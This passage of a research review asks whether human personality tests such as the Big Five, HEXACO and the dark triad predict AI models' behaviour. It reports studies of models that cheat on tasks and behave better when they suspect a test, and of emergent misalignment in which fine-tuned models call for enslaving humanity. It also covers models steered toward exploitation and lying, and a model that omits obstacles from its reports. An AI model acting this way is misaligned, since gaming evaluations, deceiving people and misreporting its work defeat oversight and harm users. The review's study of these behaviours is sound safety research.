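### Narrower questions and separate conversations

Perhaps the Big Five is just too broad. Broad traits predict single acts weakly in people as well, and psychologists get better results by asking about a specific intention. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore compared the Big Five with questions about the exact behaviour in each task, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully. They used 11 models and measured the correlation between answers and behaviour, first within one conversation and then with the questions and the task in separate conversations:

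| Behaviour | Specific questions, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that matches accuracy | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving way to a user's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking with cards | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Avoiding stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Big Five scores did not predict what the models did. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance, and two of those three were in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

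The specific questions predicted behaviour much better, but partly because answering them changed that behaviour. When a model had just answered questions about resisting social pressure, those answers were still in its context during the task. In a separate conversation, its answers stayed fairly similar (a correlation of 0.59), but its tendency to give in to pressure was uncorrelated with its earlier tendency (−0.02). Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation between answers and behaviour across conversations. The correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14 for Qwen 235B, the only model in the earlier study whose traits clearly predicted behaviour in the same direction as in humans.

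Testing in separate conversations is fairer, because an agent at work won't have the questionnaire in its context. In the last row of the table, the more firmly a model's answers expressed an intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its associations were, so an evaluator who trusted the answers would have ranked the most biased models as the least biased.

Models' answers to questions about their everyday habits have also only partly matched their behaviour. *AgentHabit* (2026) compared 14 models' usual behaviour on tasks with their answers to 23 multiple-choice questions, such as what the assistant does when it cannot satisfy all of a user's constraints. Each model answered each question ten times, with the options in a new order each time.

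The most promising result is for how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, since most of the correlation remained when the conversation changed. But this trait is quite different from cheating or deception. None of these studies tested whether a model's Honesty-Humility score predicts how often it cheats on a task, which is the comparison most needed to support using HEXACO.

### Wording and agreement

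Some of the failure may come from the way models handle rating scales. A person who agrees with "I am talkative" should disagree with "I am quiet". *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) used such pairs to measure agreement for its own sake. The researchers reversed the scores on the opposite statements and subtracted their average from the average for the straightforward ones:

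agree bias = average score on direct statements − average reversed score on opposite statements

On a five-point scale, a consistent respondent has a bias of about 0. A program that always strongly agrees scores 5 on the direct statements and 1 (6 − 5) on the opposite ones, which are reverse-scored, so its bias is 4. People averaged close to 0, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. GPT-4's bias of 0.6 was not statistically significant, but it was higher than that of 89% of the people.

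Averaging equal numbers of direct and opposite statements cancels this bias in the trait score. But the program that agrees with everything then gets a 3, the same as a respondent with a truly moderate personality. On an unbalanced scale, it gets an extreme score. Most of the early dark-factor statements raised the score of anyone who agreed, so they would have made the program look malevolent.

Those models are old, and later work found that the direction of the bias varies. For people, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for the size of the agreement effect. For language models, Braun tried 37,975 variations of yes-or-no questions and found that the models leaned towards "no" in English, according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026). That paper's tests found strong leanings towards "yes" in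 some recent models and towards "no" in others. No single correction will therefore work for every model, and a difference between two models' scores may partly reflect how each one uses the scale.

### HEXACO in simulated populations

Researchers have also tested whether human factors reappear when one model plays many people. Mercer and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute studied 310 characters played by GPT-4. Three of the six factors were coherent, with alphas of 0.94, 0.97 and 0.91, and the other three had negative alphas. A negative alpha usually means that the words in a group do not belong together, but it can also occur when the words come from opposite ends of one dimension and researchers do not reverse the scores for one end.

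The seven-factor solution did include counterparts of Emotionality and Conscientiousness. It also included a factor that contrasted boldness with being soft-spoken and leisurely, whereas the seventh factor in the human study was religiosity. Six factors explained almost the same share of the variance in GPT-4's characters (19.7%) as in people (20.2%), even though the content of the factors differed.

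Feng and colleagues set each of the six HEXACO traits in language models separately, as high, low or unspecified. They then checked whether the models' questionnaire scores moved together as they do among 500 people from Taiwan, Japan, Germany, Turkey and the Netherlands. The human groups' tables of trait correlations matched one another only moderately, with a correlation of 0.56. The correlation with the human pattern was 0.43 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.06 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Models thus add their own associations to the traits that researchers assign, and in some models these associations partly match those found in people.

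When a prompt lowered one trait, the other five shifted in a broadly human pattern in all three models (similarities of 0.55 to 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match). When a prompt raised a trait, the similarity was only between 0 and −0.29, possibly because the models already describe themselves favourably, which leaves little room for their scores to rise.

Even a perfect match would reveal little about the model's default character, because correlations across characters don't show how the model behaves when nobody assigns it a character. Suppose a model's default persona lies in 1% of tasks, and each character it plays lies somewhat more or less often. If the lying rates of the default persona and every character rose by 20 percentage points, the model would be far more dangerous, but every correlation between lying and other traits would stay the same. The same objection applies to the reliability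 results of Serapio-García and colleagues, since much of the variation they analysed came from the 50 biographies.

### Situational judgment tests

A situational judgment test describes a realistic problem and has the respondent choose what to do. Employers use these tests to select staff. With a chatbot, they avoid the need for it to rate its own traits, such as modesty, and make it harder for it to repeat memorized answers to a well-known questionnaire.

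Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Measure what Matters*, built a scenario test for police work. Experts wrote 20 scenarios, each with six reasonable responses, one for each HEXACO factor. In an invented example about a noisy party, the Conscientiousness option might be to check the regulations first, and the Agreeableness option to talk patiently with the host. A language model then produced variants with different levels of urgency, threat and ambiguity. When a response seemed to fit more than one trait, the team had it rewritten. Most of the results come from Gemma-3-4B, a small model that played police officers with detailed biographies.

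The scores were stable, with reliabilities above 0.86 across repeated runs. They also predicted results on other tests better than a HEXACO questionnaire did. Agreeableness scores from the scenarios correlated at 0.70 with performance on EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding, compared with 0.51 for Agreeableness scores from the questionnaire. But the scenario explained 38.9% of the variation in responses, while the officer's persona explained only 3.8%.

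Characters who chose the Honesty-Humility option more often did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. This is a problem for measuring honesty this way, though it may result from the test's design. All six options are respectable, so the test measures which virtue a character prefers, not whether it would do something wrong. Every choice for one trait is also a choice against the other five, so if the six totals vary equally, their correlations must average −0.20, whatever the characters are like. Two characters could also get the same profile even if one had every virtue and the other had none.

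Taubenfeld and colleagues' scenarios avoid some of this because one option expresses a trait, the other opposes it, and the model answers in its own words. In one, a user has five minutes to buy a trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten human raters preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking. Models' answers also varied much less than people's. On scenarios where people split evenly, repeated answers from one model agreed more than 90% of the time on average, and answers from ten different models agreed more than 83% of the time. This uniformity makes scores stable but leaves fewer differences between models to measure.

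Advice about a trip is still not an action. To test for cheating, the natural next step is to put the agent in a working environment with an answer key that it can access and record what it does. This is an ordinary safety evaluation, in which the taxonomy is useful only for suggesting which situations to build.

### Test awareness and human faking

Questionnaires and staged temptations both depend on the model behaving as it would elsewhere, but a personality questionnaire is very easy to recognise as a test. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes research in which several families of models moved their Big Five answers towards the socially desirable end once they could infer that someone was evaluating them.

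Disguising the test is getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without acting on it, and a model that was equally suspicious during real work would behave no differently in a test. The 43% that cheema cites for Mythos 5.2 is more relevant, because it counts only transcripts in which awareness of a test affected a choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%.

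peralice found signs that awareness can distort comparisons between models. In environments built to tempt agents into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also misreported the numbers in its own solutions, and it exploited an ordinary programming task whose scoring had flaws. peralice's tentative conclusion was that the two models lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about equally often, and that Fable 5.2 mainly holds back where the temptation is obvious.

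People also fake answers on questionnaires. A job applicant, for example, has good reason to deny having stolen from an employer. In research by Hilbig and colleagues, the scales meant to detect such flattering answers did not predict lying for money. Psychologists get around the problem with the cheating paradigm, in which people report die rolls that only they can see. AI researchers cannot easily recreate this privacy for a model, because they record everything it does, and a capable model may well detect this.

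Faking does the least damage when everyone fakes to the same extent, because the ranking stays the same. In economic games, people gave away less when the money was real, but their traits predicted who would give more about as well as when it was hypothetical. Models may not all shift by similar amounts. When peralice added the line about a benchmark to the prompt, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell by 27 percentage points and Fable 5.1's by only 4, which doubled the gap between them from 23 points to 46.

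## Whether risky behaviours cluster in AI models as they do in people

People who cheat also tend to exploit others. If the same is true of AI models, a developer who catches a model cheating should expect other risky behaviour from it. If not, each risk needs its own test, and a model's Honesty-Humility score only averages unrelated behaviours.

Researchers can change one trait in a model and see whether the others change as human data predict, an experiment psychologists cannot run on people. They can do this by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a small set of examples), steering it, or giving it a prompt that describes a character. The result differs somewhat from a human correlation, which describes people as they are. Two tendencies might change together when researchers intervene on a model, yet vary separately among the models that companies release.

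### Emergent misalignment

The best evidence for clustering is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one bad thing makes it misbehave elsewhere. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. These answers included violent advice and calls for AI to enslave humanity.

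The team's first paper on the subject, Betley et al.'s *Emergent Misalignment*, includes a control in which the training data gave the insecure code a harmless purpose, such as teaching a security class. The broad misalignment did not appear. The code was bad in both cases, so bad coding alone cannot explain the broad misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) outlines one explanation, that the model treats its training examples as evidence about the kind of author who would write them. A programmer who secretly plants security holes is probably malicious in other ways, while a lecturer who does it openly probably is not. People make the same inference about each other, and a model could have learned it from human text.

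*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes two 2025 studies that looked for this inferred character inside the models. Chen, Arditi and colleagues gave models "evil" and "kind" instructions and used the difference between the resulting activations as a "persona vector". Narrow fine-tuning shifted models along such vectors, which could account for the wider misbehaviour. Researchers at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into simpler components called features. They found "misaligned persona" features that changed with fine-tuning, and they could steer the misbehaviour using those features.

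*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* criticises this line of work for relying on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations. The criticism partly applies to persona vectors. The word "evil" already covers cruelty, greed and deceit, so a direction built from it may move all three together because of how the researchers defined it.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides stronger evidence. Harmful training in four unrelated domains drew on the same small set of activation directions, which existed in the model before fine-tuning. When the researchers removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. When they added the directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned, it became misaligned, with rates of up to 45.4% at the largest dose.

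In this experiment, removing the common core prevented the behaviour. Psychologists can't show the same for the dark factor (D), which could be just an average of overlapping traits. But the experiment measured broad misalignment as a single rate, so it doesn't show which behaviours share that core.

### Different faults behind the same rate

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) broke that single rate into separate measures of deception, sycophancy, hallucination, discrimination, toxic content, hostility to humans, dangerous content, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and tested them on 3,202 items, whereas earlier studies had typically used about fifty or fewer. They left out items on the subject of the training data because, for example, bad medical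 advice from a model trained to give it is not evidence of a wider character.

Models with similar overall rates often had very different profiles. For example, one hypothetical model might deceive in 35% of its answers and flatter in 5%, while another does the reverse, so both average 20%. OpenAI's researchers had similarly noticed that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tended to recommend harmful things. A common core could still exist, just as D coexists with differences between narcissists and psychopaths. But the differences are large enough to make an overall rate a poor guide to any one behaviour.

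Risky behaviours might also cluster because fine-tuning has damaged the model. Damage could make a model both invent facts and agree with everything, without giving it a bad character. To check for this, Domingues and colleagues tracked general ability and coherence, and trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment. The team trained each model only once on each dataset, so chance may explain some of the differences between profiles. Their eight behaviours also leave out cheating on tasks and resisting oversight.

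Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found another split, between how models behave and how they describe themselves. They fine-tuned a Qwen model separately on six narrow datasets and asked each version the same 350 questions ten times. The three versions trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and extreme sports gave at least one harmful answer to 87% to 93% of the questions. When shown descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI, they nearly always chose the misaligned one as more like themselves. The versions trained on bad security and legal advice were just as harmful (97% and 92%) but chose the aligned description every time. The version trained on insecure code, which was harmful on 65% of the questions, also chose the aligned description every time.

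These results are evidence against the idea that a single malicious character controls both conduct and self-description, but they are not conclusive, because such a character might well lie about itself. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that harmful behaviour and self-assessment lay along nearly unrelated directions in the activations. This suggests that one can change without the other, but it doesn't show whether a model that describes itself wrongly is lying or mistaken.

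### Training on dark-trait questionnaires

Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned seven models to give the darkest possible answers to questionnaires on Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy, or all three. This tests a human taxonomy more directly than studies of emergent misalignment usually do, because they usually train models on bad conduct or bad advice. The smallest training set had 36 statements, and none of the sets told the models to deceive or harm anyone.

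The researchers then gave the models a different questionnaire, the Short Dark Triad, along with moral dilemmas and a game. In half the dilemmas, the harmful act is wrong both under utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, and under deontology, which judges them by moral rules. In three rounds of the game, a model could gain by misleading another player. The questionnaire scores in the table run from 1 to 5:

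| Training | Harm endorsed when both theories reject it | Lies, out of three | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 1.03 | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | 54.0% | 1.43 | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissism | 40.3% | 1.62 | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathy | 50.2% | 1.53 | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
| All three | 44.3% | 1.44 | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |

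Training a model on any one dark trait raised its scores on all three (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy), and the model also endorsed harm more and told more lies. Whichever trait was trained, the dark version scored highest on Machiavellianism, partly because the original models did too. But psychopathy rose the most in every version, by 1.20 to 1.70 points. Training on one dark trait therefore seems to produce a generally dark model. Among the students whom Paulhus and Williams tested, the three traits correlated at only 0.25 to 0.50, so dark traits may cluster more tightly in models than in people.

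Prompted characters show the same merging. Beautiful Minds' *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality* describes a study in which Nuermaimaiti Wubuli's team compared the moral judgments of 404 people with 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, which played characters with particular dark or light traits. Dark characters gave less weight to moral norms, as dark people do, but to an extreme that people do not reach. Machiavellians, narcissists, psychopaths and sadists all responded in much the same way, even though the researchers had told the models how the traits differ. If this holds more widely, a single score for D would describe a model about as well as separate scores for the Triad.

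Lulla and colleagues think the match with people is closer than this. In their human study, lying was associated with narcissism, and in the table, the models trained on narcissism lied the most. But they told only 0.09 more lies on average than the models trained on psychopathy, with standard deviations of about 0.8. The human finding is also weak, because the statistical model that linked lying to narcissism predicted narcissism in new participants worse than guessing the average would have.

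The experiment is also limited because its analysis treats 366 runs as separate observations, although they come from only seven original models, four of them made by OpenAI. Each version took the tests five times, which shows how steady a model is, but not whether other models would react the same way. The fine-tuned models had also become so prone to short answers that they were worse at following instructions in general. This damage, rather than a change in character, could account for some of the extra harm, but it can't explain everything, because training on the opposite answers lowered the dark scores.

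### Exploitation without deception

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, made Llama 3.3 70B's answers more exploitative but not more deceptive, although human data predict that the two cluster. They identified three features that distinguished the model's answers as a dark character from its answers as a kind one, amplified them, and asked the model to rate its likely behaviour in 12 scenarios from 1 to 5. Its rating for reporting a colleague's error for personal advantage rose from 2.0 to 4.0, and its rating for letting a profitable misunderstanding continue rose from 2.0 to 3.6. Its ratings in two deception scenarios, about letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a car's defect from a buyer, stayed at 1.0. The model's choices in a separate lying game did not change either.

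The headline effect is enormous. For the 12 scenarios together, the standardised difference (d) between the steered and the normal model was 10.62, when psychologists usually call 0.8 large. It is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation:

d = (2.15 − 1.38) / 0.073 ≈ 10.6

The d of 10.62 comes from dividing a change of only 0.77 points on a five-point scale by a very small standard deviation. That standard deviation measures how much the model's score varied over five runs in each condition, and a single model gives nearly the same answers every time. In a study of people, it would reflect differences between individuals. If it were 0.7, the same change would give a d of 1.1. The d of 10.62 therefore shows that the change is repeatable, but not that it is large.

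The lying game is even less informative. A prompt telling the model to be deeply Machiavellian raised its average on the scenarios to 4.83 but did not change its choices in the game. The model also gave the same answer when the researchers swapped the payoffs of the two options, so it was probably recommending one option by default. Because the game doesn't distinguish a Machiavellian character from the normal model, it can't show that steering left deception unchanged.

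The two remaining scenarios, which test deception, can register a change. If the model answered all 12 scenarios, an average of 4.83 is possible only if both deception ratings were 3 or higher. A prompt therefore changed these ratings while steering did not, which is modest evidence for a real split.

But the split depends on what counts as deception. Letting someone keep misunderstanding a deal is at least close to deceiving them, and so is taking sole credit for a team's work, which also rose from 2.0 to 4.0. In one of the moral dilemmas, steering made the model willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. The model may have become more willing to deceive people in some ways but not others.

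Steering the model towards the dark character raised its endorsement of harm from 20% to 48% in dilemmas where both moral theories reject the harm. Steering it in the opposite direction, which should have made it kinder, also raised endorsement, to 40%. Some of the increase may therefore come from disturbing the model, regardless of the direction. The same problem could affect other experiments that use these dilemmas to show that dark traits cluster.

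Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training has protected honesty more than it has protected against exploitation. This fits the argument that training can separate traits that go together in people. To test their suggestion, researchers would have to steer a version of the model from before safety training and observe its actions, since this experiment and the fine-tuning one recorded only ratings and hypothetical choices.

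### What a split would mean for Honesty-Humility

Honesty-Humility appeals to safety researchers because it combines a reluctance to deceive people with a reluctance to exploit them. If a model could have one without the other, the combined score could hide a model that never lies but readily exploits people. Such a model might truthfully tell a confused pensioner every term of a terrible contract and then press her to sign it, and a developer who had tested it only for lying would have no warning of this.

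Scoring the four facets of Honesty-Humility separately would help, but perhaps not enough. Hiding a car's defect from a buyer is fraud, so it would fall under fairness in HEXACO, while sincerity mostly concerns flattery and false friendliness. No facet specifically covers profiting from someone's weakness without lying or breaking a rule. A developer would have to add a scale for that, and the human data could not show where it belongs among an AI model's traits.

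D would face the same difficulty, since it combines callousness with deceitfulness, and so would politeness in the Big Five. The difficulty is most serious for HEXACO, because the case for using it in AI rests largely on its honesty-humility factor. Two scenarios in one Llama model are too little evidence to abandon it, but they are enough reason not to assume that a truthful model won't exploit people.

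### Shaping traits with prompts

Prompts are an easier way to change a model's traits. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) used them to set each Big Five trait to high, medium or low. It then gave the models standard tests of truthfulness, moral judgment, hazardous knowledge and general knowledge, and checked whether they abandoned an answer when a user objected.

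Low Conscientiousness had the largest effect, reducing three models' scores on safety tests by 20 to 40 percentage points. But it also substantially lowered their general knowledge scores. A model playing someone lazy and careless will get more questions wrong on any subject, so the lower ethics scores may have little to do with ethics.

Changes that leave general knowledge intact are more informative. High Extraversion lowered truthfulness scores by 4.6 to 9.4 points with little effect on knowledge. Fitz and colleagues also combined low Agreeableness, low Conscientiousness and high Neuroticism to imitate the Dark Triad. This lowered scores for everyday moral judgment by 26.4 points in GPT-4.1 and 22.0 in Llama 3 70B, while general knowledge scores fell by less than 3 points. The result supports clustering, since changing a few broad traits changed answers to specific moral questions.

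Oddly, though, low Conscientiousness badly damaged general knowledge by itself but not in the combination. The wording of the prompts may matter as much as the traits, and the researchers acknowledge that small changes in wording can change the results a lot.

HEXACO gives a more detailed prediction, because it assigns anger to low Agreeableness and flattery to low Honesty-Humility. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, had three models continue provocative pieces of text while playing characters with high or low traits. A classifier then estimated the probability that each continuation was toxic. The averages, in percent, were:

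| Model | No character | Low Agreeableness | Low Honesty-Humility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.2 | 33.0 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.2 | 31.8 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 26.1 | 36.7 | 18.1 |

Disagreeable characters were more toxic in all three models, but dishonest characters (those low in Honesty-Humility) were less toxic than the models' normal output because they flattered people. On milder prompts, the dishonest character raised the share of GPT-4o-mini's texts with a clearly positive tone from 34.5% to 92.0%. A developer who checked only for toxic language would have considered the dishonest character an improvement.

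The models may just have been following instructions, so this result may be weaker support for HEXACO than it looks. Wang and colleagues based their prompts on descriptions of high and low scorers, and HEXACO's standard description of someone low in Honesty-Humility includes flattery. Effects on behaviours the description doesn't mention are better evidence of clustering, and these were small. Low Honesty-Humility raised the average social bias score from 1.55 to 2.49 in GPT-4o-mini and from 1.50 to 2.72 in Llama, on a scale from −100 to 100. In Qwen, it fell slightly.

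Moral dilemmas give a more direct comparison with people. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Large Language Models and Its Impact on Moral Judgment*, gave 60 dilemmas to 215 Chinese adults and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5. High Honesty-Humility, Agreeableness and Conscientiousness each made all three models less inclined to choose the utilitarian option, but only the effect of Honesty-Humility was consistent with the human pattern. The models could again be merging separate traits, this time into one generally good character. The study is weaker evidence about risk, since refusing to sacrifice one person to save five is not obviously safer.

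In *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025) propose that several mixtures of HEXACO facets can produce sycophancy, so it may not be a single trait. One mixture combines gentleness, emotional dependence and low diligence, as in someone who agrees to keep the peace and doesn't check the facts. Another combines flexibility, liveliness and low fairness, as in someone who agrees in order to gain something. Two models could therefore flatter users equally often, but only flattery from the second mixture would suggest that a model might also exploit people.

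The evidence on whether risky behaviours cluster in AI models as they do in people is still preliminary. Jain and colleagues compared the direction for sycophancy with the directions for the six HEXACO factors in a few small models. The sycophancy direction was closest to Extraversion. It was also somewhat similar to Honesty-Humility, and they attribute this similarity to modesty. If they are right, modest models flatter more, whereas HEXACO associates flattery with low Honesty-Humility. The similarities might also reflect a cheerful or deferential style in the example texts. They had not yet tested whether adding or removing these traits changes how sycophantic a model is.

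### Cheating rates across unmodified models

Few people will use a model trained on a psychopathy questionnaire. Released models differ from one another for other reasons, such as the tasks their developers rewarded, so behaviours that cluster under malicious training may not cluster in released models. A company choosing a model needs to know whether the released models that cheat more also deceive and exploit people more.

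Cheating, at least, varies enough between models to study. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* for December 2026 reports how often models cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These rates are based on what agents did rather than how they rated themselves. The gap between the two Google models shows that a model's developer is not a reliable guide to how often it cheats.

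A low cheating rate does not guarantee that a model will report candidly on its work. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, but *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that in two tests it failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

Cheating and concealment could still go together across models. Gray Swan compared GPT-6.2 Astra with other companies' models, while OpenAI compared it with an earlier model of its own, so GPT-6.2 Astra could be less candid than its predecessor and still more candid than Grok 4.7. The setting also matters, since OpenAI found that extra instructions in its coding agent substantially reduced the omissions.

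To settle this, researchers would have to measure both behaviours in the same models under the same conditions. Even then, the estimate would be imprecise. With the 20 models on Gray Swan's cheating benchmark, an observed correlation of 0.50 would have a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.77. The real uncertainty would be greater, because models from the same developer are not independent.

Differences in ability could also create a false cluster. A weak model may cheat because it cannot solve the task, and misreport its results because it has lost track of what it did. Cheating and misreporting would then correlate across models even if no common disposition caused them. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing models of similar ability, or by using tasks that no model can complete honestly.

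Test awareness could hide a real cluster of risky behaviours. If some models refrain from cheating only when they recognise a trap, as peralice suspected of Claude Fable 5.2, their cheating rates will look unrelated to their other faults. A cheating rate is most useful for choosing a model for work that resembles the test scenarios, such as coding tasks where the model could find a hidden answer key. It is much weaker evidence of how the model would treat a confused customer.
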